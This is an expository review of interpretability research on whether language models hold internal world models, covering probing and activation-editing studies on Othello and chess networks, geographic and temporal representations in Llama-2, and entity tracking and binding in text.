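A person following a game updates the board after every move, but a transformer can't do this for long. The finished board for move 29 appears only in a late layer, where the early layers at move 30 can't use it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg point out that updating the board move by move would take about 60 layers, one for each move in a game, and the Othello network has eight.

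Many of OthelloGPT's neurons appear to follow narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that earlier researchers found in an early layer. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is only a rule of thumb, because it ignores whose discs occupy B4 and C4. It also covers only part of one line, so other parts of the board need their own rules.

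To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree uses up to four yes-or-no tests of the position, such as whether E2 is empty, to predict how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty tile followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then a disc belonging to the player to move.

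If a neuron implements its rule, switching it off should lower the predicted probability of a move that is legal because of the pattern in that rule, and lower it less when the same move is legal for another reason. For each of the 60 tiles, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal and switched off the neurons that matched the first. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when the first pattern made it legal and by 0.031 when the second did. It fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 5.8% of the first group of cases and 1.5% of the second. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms that their trees don't capture.

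This finding is compatible with the claim that the network has a world model, even though a collection of special cases is not what most people mean by knowing the rules of Othello. The early layers work out the board position, and the later rules, carried out by neurons in layers 5 and 6, detect patterns in that position that make moves legal. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires only that the network represent the state, however inelegantly it computes or uses it.

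The local rules matter for novel queries because a neuron that checks one diagonal for one legal move doesn't help count discs. A network could have thousands of such neurons and still lack any component that reads the board for another purpose. It would, however, have an accurate representation of the board that new components could learn to read.

The network doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Most empty tiles are legal moves by then, so simpler clues may be enough. The board was also harder to read late in the game, which fits the theory that prediction becomes less demanding as the game runs out. But editing the network's board after move 30 still cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so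 the network still uses its board alongside any shortcuts.

### Asking a chess network where the knight is

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a transformer on 200,000 chess games, using a notation that gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. For example, "f1b5" moves whatever piece is on f1 to b5. This notation makes it possible to test whether the network tracks the board. If the list of moves ends in a bare "f1", the network has to predict where that piece will go. If the piece is a bishop, a prediction of g1 would suggest that the network has lost track of it, since a bishop can't move sideways.

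The network predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player actually moved, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could have moved. The second score may be lower because the training data contain moves that people had reasons to play, not every move that the rules allow.

Predicting a move's destination tests both whether the network knows where a piece is and whether it knows where that piece might sensibly go. To test the first separately, Toshniwal and colleagues added letters for the pieces, so that a list of moves could end in "N" for knight and the network would have to name a square holding a knight. It named a correct square in 100% of cases when the player was about to move the kind of piece given by the letter, and in 99.6% when the player was about to move another kind. With only 15,000 training games, the figures were 91.3% and 89.3%.

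The network had to learn this question before it could answer it, even though the test looks like direct questioning. In the version trained on 200,000 games, a piece letter preceded 15% of the moves in the training data. After "N", the network learned to predict the square from which a knight was about to move, so answering the question was part of next-token prediction. The test positions were new, but the network had seen the question hundreds of thousands of times in training. A network trained without these letters can't answer, because it hasn't learned what "N" means.

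With 15,000 training games, the letters also raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0% to 88.4%, even though the move lists in the test games did not include them. Training a network to report part of the state apparently helped it track the state.

### Chess boards and the strength of the players

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied the probing and editing methods used on Othello models to chess models. Karvonen trained two networks, one character at a time, on the text of 16 million games people had played online. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest setting. A linear probe classified each square as having one of 13 possible contents with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network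 with random weights.

For the edits, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move, say a pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's weights for "my pawn on C2" from the activations. The network then produced five moves, which Karvonen checked against a board without the pawn. They were legal 92% of the time, up from 40.5% without the edit.

Part of this gain came only from the network no longer moving the erased pawn. It is more telling that 14.6% of the edited network's moves were illegal on the real board, compared with 0.1% normally. Some of these moves put another piece on the square where the pawn still stood, which suggests that the network treated the square as empty. But the edits were less precise than in Othello, and erasing one pawn also made the positions of other pawns less distinct. In other chess networks, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*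 (2026) found only a weak causal link between the board that a probe reads and the move that the network predicts.

Human games also contain information about skill, which random games lack, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. A network that could estimate the players' strength would therefore predict their moves better. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The networks' training data included only the moves, not the ratings.

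Karvonen then averaged the activations for 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference to edit the network. Subtracting this difference cut the larger network's win rate against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it had little effect in ordinary games, but raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as played by weak players. The network probably inferred poor play from the random opening and predicted poor moves to match, even though it could find better ones.

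This network can clearly do more than its output shows. The result also fits the theory, because the network represents a fact about the world that its training made useful. The edit changed how well the network played but did not make it output a rating.

### Networks that learn more than one game

Chess is a poor test of whether a general language model can handle new questions, because the model's training text is full of opening theory, annotated games and lessons. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, evaluators increasingly use altered games such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting position. When researchers train a small network from scratch, they can also choose exactly which rules it learns.

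In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two versions of Othello at once, with 20 million games of each. In one variant, a move that traps a line of discs flips only the two at the ends. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any tile next to one of their own discs. The lists of moves aren't labeled with the game being played.

The networks used a shared representation of the board across games. When Chawla and colleagues trained a probe on positions from ordinary Othello and used it to edit positions in a variant, the edits worked nearly as well as those made with the variant's own probe. In another experiment, the two games had the same rules, but the second used scrambled names for the tiles. The similarity between the two games' probe weights was only 0.03, but it rose to 0.98 after a single rotation of the activation space, compared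 with 0.68 for randomly shuffled weights. The shared representation therefore describes the structure of the board and doesn't depend on particular tokens.

Sharing a board raises a problem when the same moves lead to different positions. If a move traps three discs, ordinary Othello turns all of them, while the first variant leaves the middle one alone. As long as both games remain possible, the best prediction for a move x after a sequence s is

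P(x | s) = P(A | s) · L_A(x)/N_A + P(B | s) · L_B(x)/N_B

where A and B are the games, L is 1 if x is legal in that game and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of legal moves. The network needs to know where the two boards differ and how likely each game is. Chawla and colleagues found that its codes for the two games diverged most on the tiles where the boards most often conflict, and that a small set of components in layers 4 and 5 determined which rules it applied. Before any edit, ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games. Pushing these components one way raised that share to 68%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 1%.

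One representation of the board can thus serve two sets of rules, which is more flexibility than the single-game experiments showed. But the network learned each set from 20 million games, and the experiment doesn't show that it could apply a third set after a brief introduction. Both sets also determine the same thing, which moves are legal next. The results come from one size of network and from equal mixtures of two games.

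The variant in which discs disappear shows that the network largely stops computing a board that no longer helps it to predict moves, even though the moves completely determine that board and the network can compute it. Some sequences are legal both in the variant and in ordinary Othello, but they quickly become rare. Among 20 million random games of the variant, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19 to be legal in both games at move 10, and at most one after move 12. A longer sequence that is legal in both is therefore almost certainly ordinary Othello. On such sequences, a probe for the ordinary board was right about 99% of the time in layer 5, while the probe for the variant's board was right only 67% of the time, although it was highly accurate on typical games of the variant. Editing layer 2 to favour the variant raised the second probe's accuracy to 77%.

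## Reading places and dates out of general language models

In the game experiments, the researchers chose all the training data and could work out the true state of the board after every move. General language models train on text about almost everything, so there is no single true state to compare them with, and researchers look for facts they can check independently, such as where a city is or when a person died.

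### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this on a large scale with Meta's Llama-2 models. They collected the names of places, people and works, along with news headlines, and ran each through the models. At every layer, they recorded the activations at the name's last token. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights

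Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term is the probe's squared error. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A layer produces between 4,096 and 8,192 activations per name, so a probe without a penalty could memorise many of its training examples.

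This table gives the fit (R²) on names the probes were not trained on. Guessing the average every time would give an R² of 0.

| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
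| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Larger models did better on every dataset. The fit was worst for New York, where most of the places are obscure. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate than linear ones, and sometimes less accurate. Asking for the latitude and longitude first in the prompt also made little difference. The models apparently compute a place's rough location whenever its name comes up, which makes sense if they have to be able to predict any continuation.

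Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could produce a good map even from a model that has none. If the activations contained only a yes-or-no signal for each country, the probe could multiply each signal by that country's average latitude and longitude, placing every location near the middle of its country. The geometry would then come from the researchers' labels.

To test for this, they left one country at a time out of the probes' training data and checked where the probes put its places. The error for a place was the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so chance is 50%. For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 26% to 43%, not far from chance. Leaving out a century hardly changed the error for historical figures'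 dates (11.5% against 11.9%).

The probes tended to place a country left out of their training data in the right direction but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the models represent space itself, because signals for regions larger than a country could produce the same result.

### Geography in word statistics

Texts about neighbouring places share much of their vocabulary, so one can learn some geography by counting words. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that one can recover the relative locations of cities from which words occur together. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had such statistics in mind when they questioned whether the maps in Llama-2 were learned in their sense. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of the earlier word-counting work but pointed out that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did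 not test how well such statistics would do on their own datasets, which were much larger.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made this comparison for the worldwide places and the historical figures using static word vectors. Each word's vector is a fixed list of 300 numbers that summarises which words appear near it in a large body of text. A name's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and no network processes the name. Two places with the same name get the same average, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. The results below are for names that have an article vector.

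| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
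| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Word statistics thus account for a large part of the fit that Gurnee and Tegmark reported. The article vectors have an advantage because each is already matched to the right place or person, while a language model has to work that out from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, as does much of the data. Still, they match Llama-2-7B on dates, but on places Llama-2-7B has less than a third of their median error.

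Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and western ones to the names of American universities. A probe can use these words to estimate longitude, even though they don't state it.

R² is also a poor measure of how detailed a map is. Someone who knew only which country each place was in, and always guessed the average position of that country's places, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), though GloVe's hardly correlated at all (0.06 and 0.05). When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's country, R² went up.

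Llama-2-7B contains more information about where places lie within a country than those correlations suggest. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, a new probe reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 within countries. Most of this information remained after Barenholtz removed what it shared with the static vectors. But a probe trained on the whole world mostly learns to tell countries apart.

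Barenholtz also left out whole continents, and every representation then did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. A model that stores the Earth as a globe could fail this test, because longitude is not a linear function of a point's position on a sphere. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* describes probes that predict a landmark's three coordinates on a globe instead of its latitude and longitude. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained probes to minimise distance along the Earth's surface and got more recognisable maps than with ordinary squared error. A failure to extrapolate latitude and longitude therefore doesn't show that a model stores only a list of countries.

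### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics produce such orderly representations. Methods for computing word vectors work from a table of how strongly each pair of words is associated:

M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

Here P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs. For two months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and February, for example, have about the same association as November and December.

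Karkada and colleagues prove that the word vectors then consist of waves. If m is the number of the month, the two largest components are, up to a shift of the starting point,

a cos(2πm/12) and a sin(2πm/12)

and these place the twelve months on a circle. Smaller components go through several cycles a year. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and a linear probe can recover the date by adding up waves of different lengths. The researchers found similar shapes in the activations of language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of the chords in Bach's chorales.

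The months still form a circle even if one deletes every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of Wikipedia, because the other words contain enough information to put the months in order. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite.

Language models can also use context to interpret ambiguous words such as "May", which fixed vectors can't. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the representations of the months form a better circle in later layers.

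Even a map built from word associations could in principle help a model answer a new question, because those associations reflect real geography. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look at the model's answers.

### Editing a year or a city

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights resembled their probes. One neuron in Llama-2-7B tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, with a correlation of 0.77. They prompted the model with statements that a famous work was written in "19", so that the next token would supply the decade, and set the neuron to a range of values. Changing this one neuron changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tested.

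They also switched off individual neurons to see which predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, these included the word "Europe" at the end of a phrase about Mount Etna. For another, they were mostly codes for climate types. A neuron that appears to track location may therefore track something that varies with location, such as climate.

Chen and colleagues edited how GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, represents the locations of cities. They gave it a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", and adjusted the city's activations in 80 small steps so that a probe's estimate of its location moved either towards the true coordinates or away from them. Moving the estimate towards the true coordinates raised the model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving it away cut accuracy by about 50 points, to almost zero.

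Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates could not help much. But the second edit may simply have damaged the activations. A probe's error can grow without limit, so 80 steps that increase it may produce activations unlike any the model normally produces. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues compared their edits with random noise, which had no effect, but they report no such comparison for the model's own next-word predictions.

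Moving a city to a particular place in the model's activations and getting the matching answer would be more convincing. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's final layer, then edited Tokyo's activations to match the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan and China, but not by enough to change its answer. By comparison, edits to the Othello network nearly always led it to predict the legal moves for the edited board.

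*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, uses the GPT-Neo experiment to illustrate the kind of intervention it discusses. It notes that the models had trained only on objectives like next-token prediction, without human feedback. But text often states which country a city is in, so the country question was hardly new to them.

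### Editing left and right

Besides fixed locations on a map, a model has to represent arrangements that a prompt has just described. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for six spatial relations. After they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, the directions for opposite relations were nearly opposite, and the direction for "above and right" was close to the sum of those for "above" and "right".

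They then added one of these directions to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was:

| Direction added | Answers that matched it |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

The model often gives the answer that the researchers push it towards. But they added the direction at the last token and then checked for the corresponding word, so the edit may only have made the word "left" more likely, without moving the object in any internal scene. Asking about a consequence could distinguish these possibilities. If the edit moves the cup to the left of the book, the model should also answer that the book is to the right of the cup.

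*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its models had to follow a series of spatial instructions. When the researchers replaced middle-layer activations with those for a different spatial state, the answers shifted towards the path implied by that state. Replacing final-layer activations had little effect, much as in the Othello network.

Relative distance has been harder to locate. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) reports preliminary results from swapping activations between prompts that place something "near" a city and prompts that give a distance, such as "two hundred miles from" a city. Swaps at the end of the number had a strong effect in the early layers, while swaps at "miles from" had weaker effects that were spread more widely across the network.

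### Six months after August

Calendar questions are useful here because a simple calculation gives the right answer. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in language models' activations. They found these circles with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Based on interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they concluded that the models use the circles to add days to weekdays and months to calendar months.

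Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but adds months using ordinary arithmetic. To add six months to August, it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, instead of moving half a turn around the circle. The components it uses for the addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12.

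The two findings need not conflict. If a model is asked which month comes six months after August, and an edit to the circle changes August to September, the answer should move to March whether the model moves around the circle or adds 9 and 6. The edit would show that the model uses the circle to identify the starting month, but not that it calculates with the circle.

The second method is also more interesting for novel queries. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for different tasks, so it doesn't need a separate one for each calendar. A representation can evidently be useful beyond its original task if the model can convert it into a form that a general-purpose mechanism can use. These particular questions probably aren't new, though, because people often write about dates a few months apart.

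### Drawing a map from a model's answers

One can also question a model directly instead of reading its activations. In August 2025 a blogger called henry published *how does a blind model see the earth*, which divides the world into a grid of latitudes and longitudes and asks a model whether each point is "Land" or "Water". At a spacing of two degrees, that takes 16,200 questions, one for each point. Each pixel of the resulting map is shaded by the probability the model gives to "Land" rather than "Water". Where a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, henry usually asked about each point four times and used the share of "Land" answers.

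The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, the map showed smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and larger models produced recognisable continents. henry chose not to score the maps against a real one, so comparisons between models depend on the viewer's judgement. Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, picked out Gemini 2.5 Flash's map as one of the better ones, while henry was puzzled by the Gemini maps in general.

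This method tests whether the model itself can answer, whereas a probe trained on true coordinates computes the answer from the model's activations. The model has to interpret the question, find the relevant information and turn it into a word, and it can fail at any of these steps.

The later training steps may matter a lot. In the Qwen 2.5 family, a version adapted for programming drew a much worse map than the general version, although both started from the same base model. The extra training may have damaged the model's geographical information, or only made the model worse at using it to answer. Probing both versions would help show which.

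A model can therefore contain more geographic information than a bad map shows. One commenter on the post pointed out that a person might be able to draw the world from memory but not be able to say what lies at a given latitude and longitude. Another had asked GPT-4 in 2023 to write code that draws individual countries, and thought the results showed more geography than the grid did.

A good map is also hard to interpret, because the model may have read many of the coordinates in its training data. Wikipedia gives coordinates for many places, and public databases list millions more. henry replies that the exact question is very unlikely to have been in the training data, and that a model that had memorised places would show spikes of land around cities instead of smooth continents. This is a good argument against pure memorisation, but not against interpolation. If a model has read that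 there are towns at 15° N, 12° E and at 15° N, 14° E, it can guess that the point between them is land too. Such guesses also produce smooth areas of land, and they require only text about coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes went from a place's name to its coordinates, while henry's grid went from coordinates to a fact about the place. A model could answer the grid's questions using what it has read about numbers, without using the information that a probe finds in the activations for "Paris". To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher would have to edit it and see whether the answers on the grid changed.

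Even then, nobody could be sure how new the question was unless they controlled the model's training data. Some researchers have therefore trained small models from scratch on the geometry of cities, or given a model only the distances from an unnamed city to other places and asked it to name the city.

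## Reading who has what and what is where from a text

A prompt can describe a situation that nobody has described before, such as someone moving a key twice among seven boxes, and then ask which box holds the key. The model can't have memorised the answer, which avoids the main difficulty with questions about cities and dates. Researchers can also work out the true state after every sentence, as they can after every move in Othello.

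### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such states in two language models, BART and T5. One set of texts lists the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other consists of transcripts of a text adventure in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. The researchers fine-tuned the models to continue these texts, then probed them for single propositions, such as "the third beaker has 1 red" or "the chest is locked".

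To do this, they wrote each proposition as a sentence, ran it through the same model and averaged the activations into one vector. They then took the text's activations at the words that first described the beaker. The probe used a linear map to turn these into a second vector and chose the proposition whose vector matched it best. For the adventures, they averaged the activations over every mention of an object, and the probe labelled each proposition true, false or unknown, since the player may not have explored every room.

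BART and T5 read the input text in both directions, so their activations at the words that first describe a beaker can reflect later instructions. Most current language models read only from left to right, so their activations there can't reflect anything that happens later in the text.

| Method | Beakers with the right contents | Adventure objects and pairs with every proposition right |
|---|---|---|
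| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Probe a network with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Probe BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| Probe T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |

The probe often failed to get a whole situation right. With T5, it recovered the states of all seven beakers in 14.3% of cases and the complete state of the adventure in 53.8%.

Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the activations. They took two texts that began with the same beakers. The first beaker was drained in the first text, and the second beaker in the second text. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. If the model now treated both beakers as empty, its next instruction should use neither. The share of T5's continuations that fitted both texts rose from 37.9% to 75.4%, and BART's rose from 20.4% to 57.7%.

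*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) reanalysed these results and found them weaker than they look. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers in the test still had their original contents. Another 24.9% had become empty, which the word "drain" often signals. The probe was right about 86.8% of these easy cases and only 3.1% of the others. In the adventures, one can guess correctly 88.5% of the time while ignoring everything the player did. The edits have a similar flaw, because the copied activations always came from a beaker that had just been drained completely in the text. They may have carried over only a trace of the word "drain", and no general information about the beaker's contents.

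### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed a task without these shortcuts. A short version might read: "The key is in Box 1 and the hat is in Box 2. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. Put the bell into Box 1. Box 2 contains the". A correct continuation names only the hat and the key. The real task has seven boxes, up to three objects in each, and up to twelve operations. The objects are random, and no operation empties a box regardless of what it holds, so no single word reveals the answer.

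Kim and Schuster report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box being asked about. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) does the same, because a model can answer questions about an untouched box by copying from the first sentence.

GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, mostly repeated the initial contents of the box. The best GPT-3.5 model was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to a box. All the GPT-3.5 models tested had trained on code as well as text, and all did better than the GPT-3 models, which had trained mainly on text. Code may teach models to track state because a program's later lines depend on the current values of its variables.

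Kim and Schuster then fine-tuned the original T5 on examples of the task, and it answered new examples in the same format nearly perfectly. The same network trained from random weights learned little beyond answering that boxes were empty. Training on ordinary text had evidently made the task learnable for T5, even though the related Flan-T5 models failed when prompted without fine-tuning on the task.

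Newer models do much better. Given two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B names the exact contents 91% of the time after one change and 57% after seven. The test format may also make models look worse than they are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can follow objects through natural stories, a task on which people are far from perfect.

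### Alice in France, Bob in Thailand

To answer questions like these, a model has to connect each object with the right box, not just detect that the text mentions both. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied it in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* using texts that say Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in.

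They proposed that the activations at each name and each country are the sum of two vectors:

activations at the k-th country = f(country) + b(k)

activations at the k-th name = g(name) + c(k)

The first vector represents the word. The second, the binding vector, depends only on k, which is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. To find out where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose binding vector corresponds to Bob's.

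If this is right, exchanging b(1) and b(2) should move Alice to Thailand and Bob to France without changing the representation of any word. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference b(2) − b(1) by averaging over 500 texts. They then added it to the activations at France and subtracted it from those at Thailand. They did the same for the names. The table gives the share of answers that still agreed with the text in LLaMA-30B:

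| Binding vectors exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of vectors reversed nearly all the answers, and exchanging both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence than the edits to GPT-Neo's city coordinates, which mostly failed to produce the matching answer. The researchers also changed the representation while the model was answering a question, a requirement the Othello edits could not meet. The answer, "Bangkok", doesn't appear in the text, so the model has to combine what it has just read about Bob with what it learned about Thailand in training.

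Binding vectors also work across tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt erased them from texts with three people and three countries, accuracy fell to about chance (33%). They then put in vectors from other tasks, and those from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors. A model can therefore use the same method of binding for many kinds of fact, including new combinations. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound things differently. With Stuart Russell, they later developed probes that read whole propositions from a model to monitor it.

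### Looking the answer up

Later studies traced how a model gets from the question to the answer. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) did this for the box task without any operations. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories about two characters who may not know what the other is doing. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, the process runs roughly as follows:

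1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token. Attention matches them with the marks stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
4. A further lookup uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

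Prakash and colleagues call the third and fourth steps lookbacks. The marks at the last token act as a pointer, the matching marks at the earlier word act as an address, and the retrieved information is the payload.

To test the last step, the researchers copied activations from a similar story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Copying the last token's activations from a layer after the 56th changed the answer to "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the last token evidently contains a pointer to the first drink rather than the drink itself. All the experiments used 80 stories for which the model had answered correctly, so they show how the model gets answers right but don't measure how often it does.

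Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce this arrangement because a model has no information, while it reads, about which questions will come later. Labelling facts so that it can find them again takes less work than preparing answers to every possible question.

With longer lists, marks for order are no longer enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguished three ways of looking up an answer. Their method works on a text like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. They replaced the last token's activations with those from another text, where Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The model's answer then depends on what the copied activations contain:

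| Content of the copied activations | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The second pair (positional) | Jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann (lexical) | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" (reflexive) | Pie |

In lists of twenty groups, Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers and often led it to a neighbouring group, while the other two mechanisms helped it find the right one. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

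The facts in these texts stayed the same once stated. If a text describes objects moving, a model could update its representation of every box after each sentence, or it could combine the sentences only when asked a question.

### Seven boxes and one question

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested which of these happens in CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B. They used the box task with a description, up to twelve operations and an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes at the final "the" for each of the 100 possible objects. A global probe predicts which of the seven boxes, if any, holds the object. A local probe predicts only whether the object is in the box named in the unfinished sentence, and a mention probe predicts whether the object has been mentioned at all.

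Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text, so the most informative results are for objects that do. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes scored below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 for chance. The local probes reached almost 0.9, and the mention probes were also highly accurate. The activations at the last token therefore contain information about which objects the text mentioned and which are in Box 1, but little about where the other mentioned objects are. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

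The difference is smaller than 0.3 against 0.9 suggests, because a local probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right about roughly six in seven of the mentioned objects. A better measure is that the local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. Tang and colleagues also trained probes at the box number in each earlier operation, to see whether the model had already computed that box's current contents. These probes found 29% of the objects, and only 13% of those they placed in the box were there. The contents of a box are therefore much easier to read after the question about it than at the earlier operations.

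Once it reaches the question, the model seems to gather the relevant objects from all over the text in parallel rather than work through the operations in order. If one layer handled the first change to Box 1 and a later layer handled the second, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. But probes for the earlier contents did best in about the same layers as probes for the final contents.

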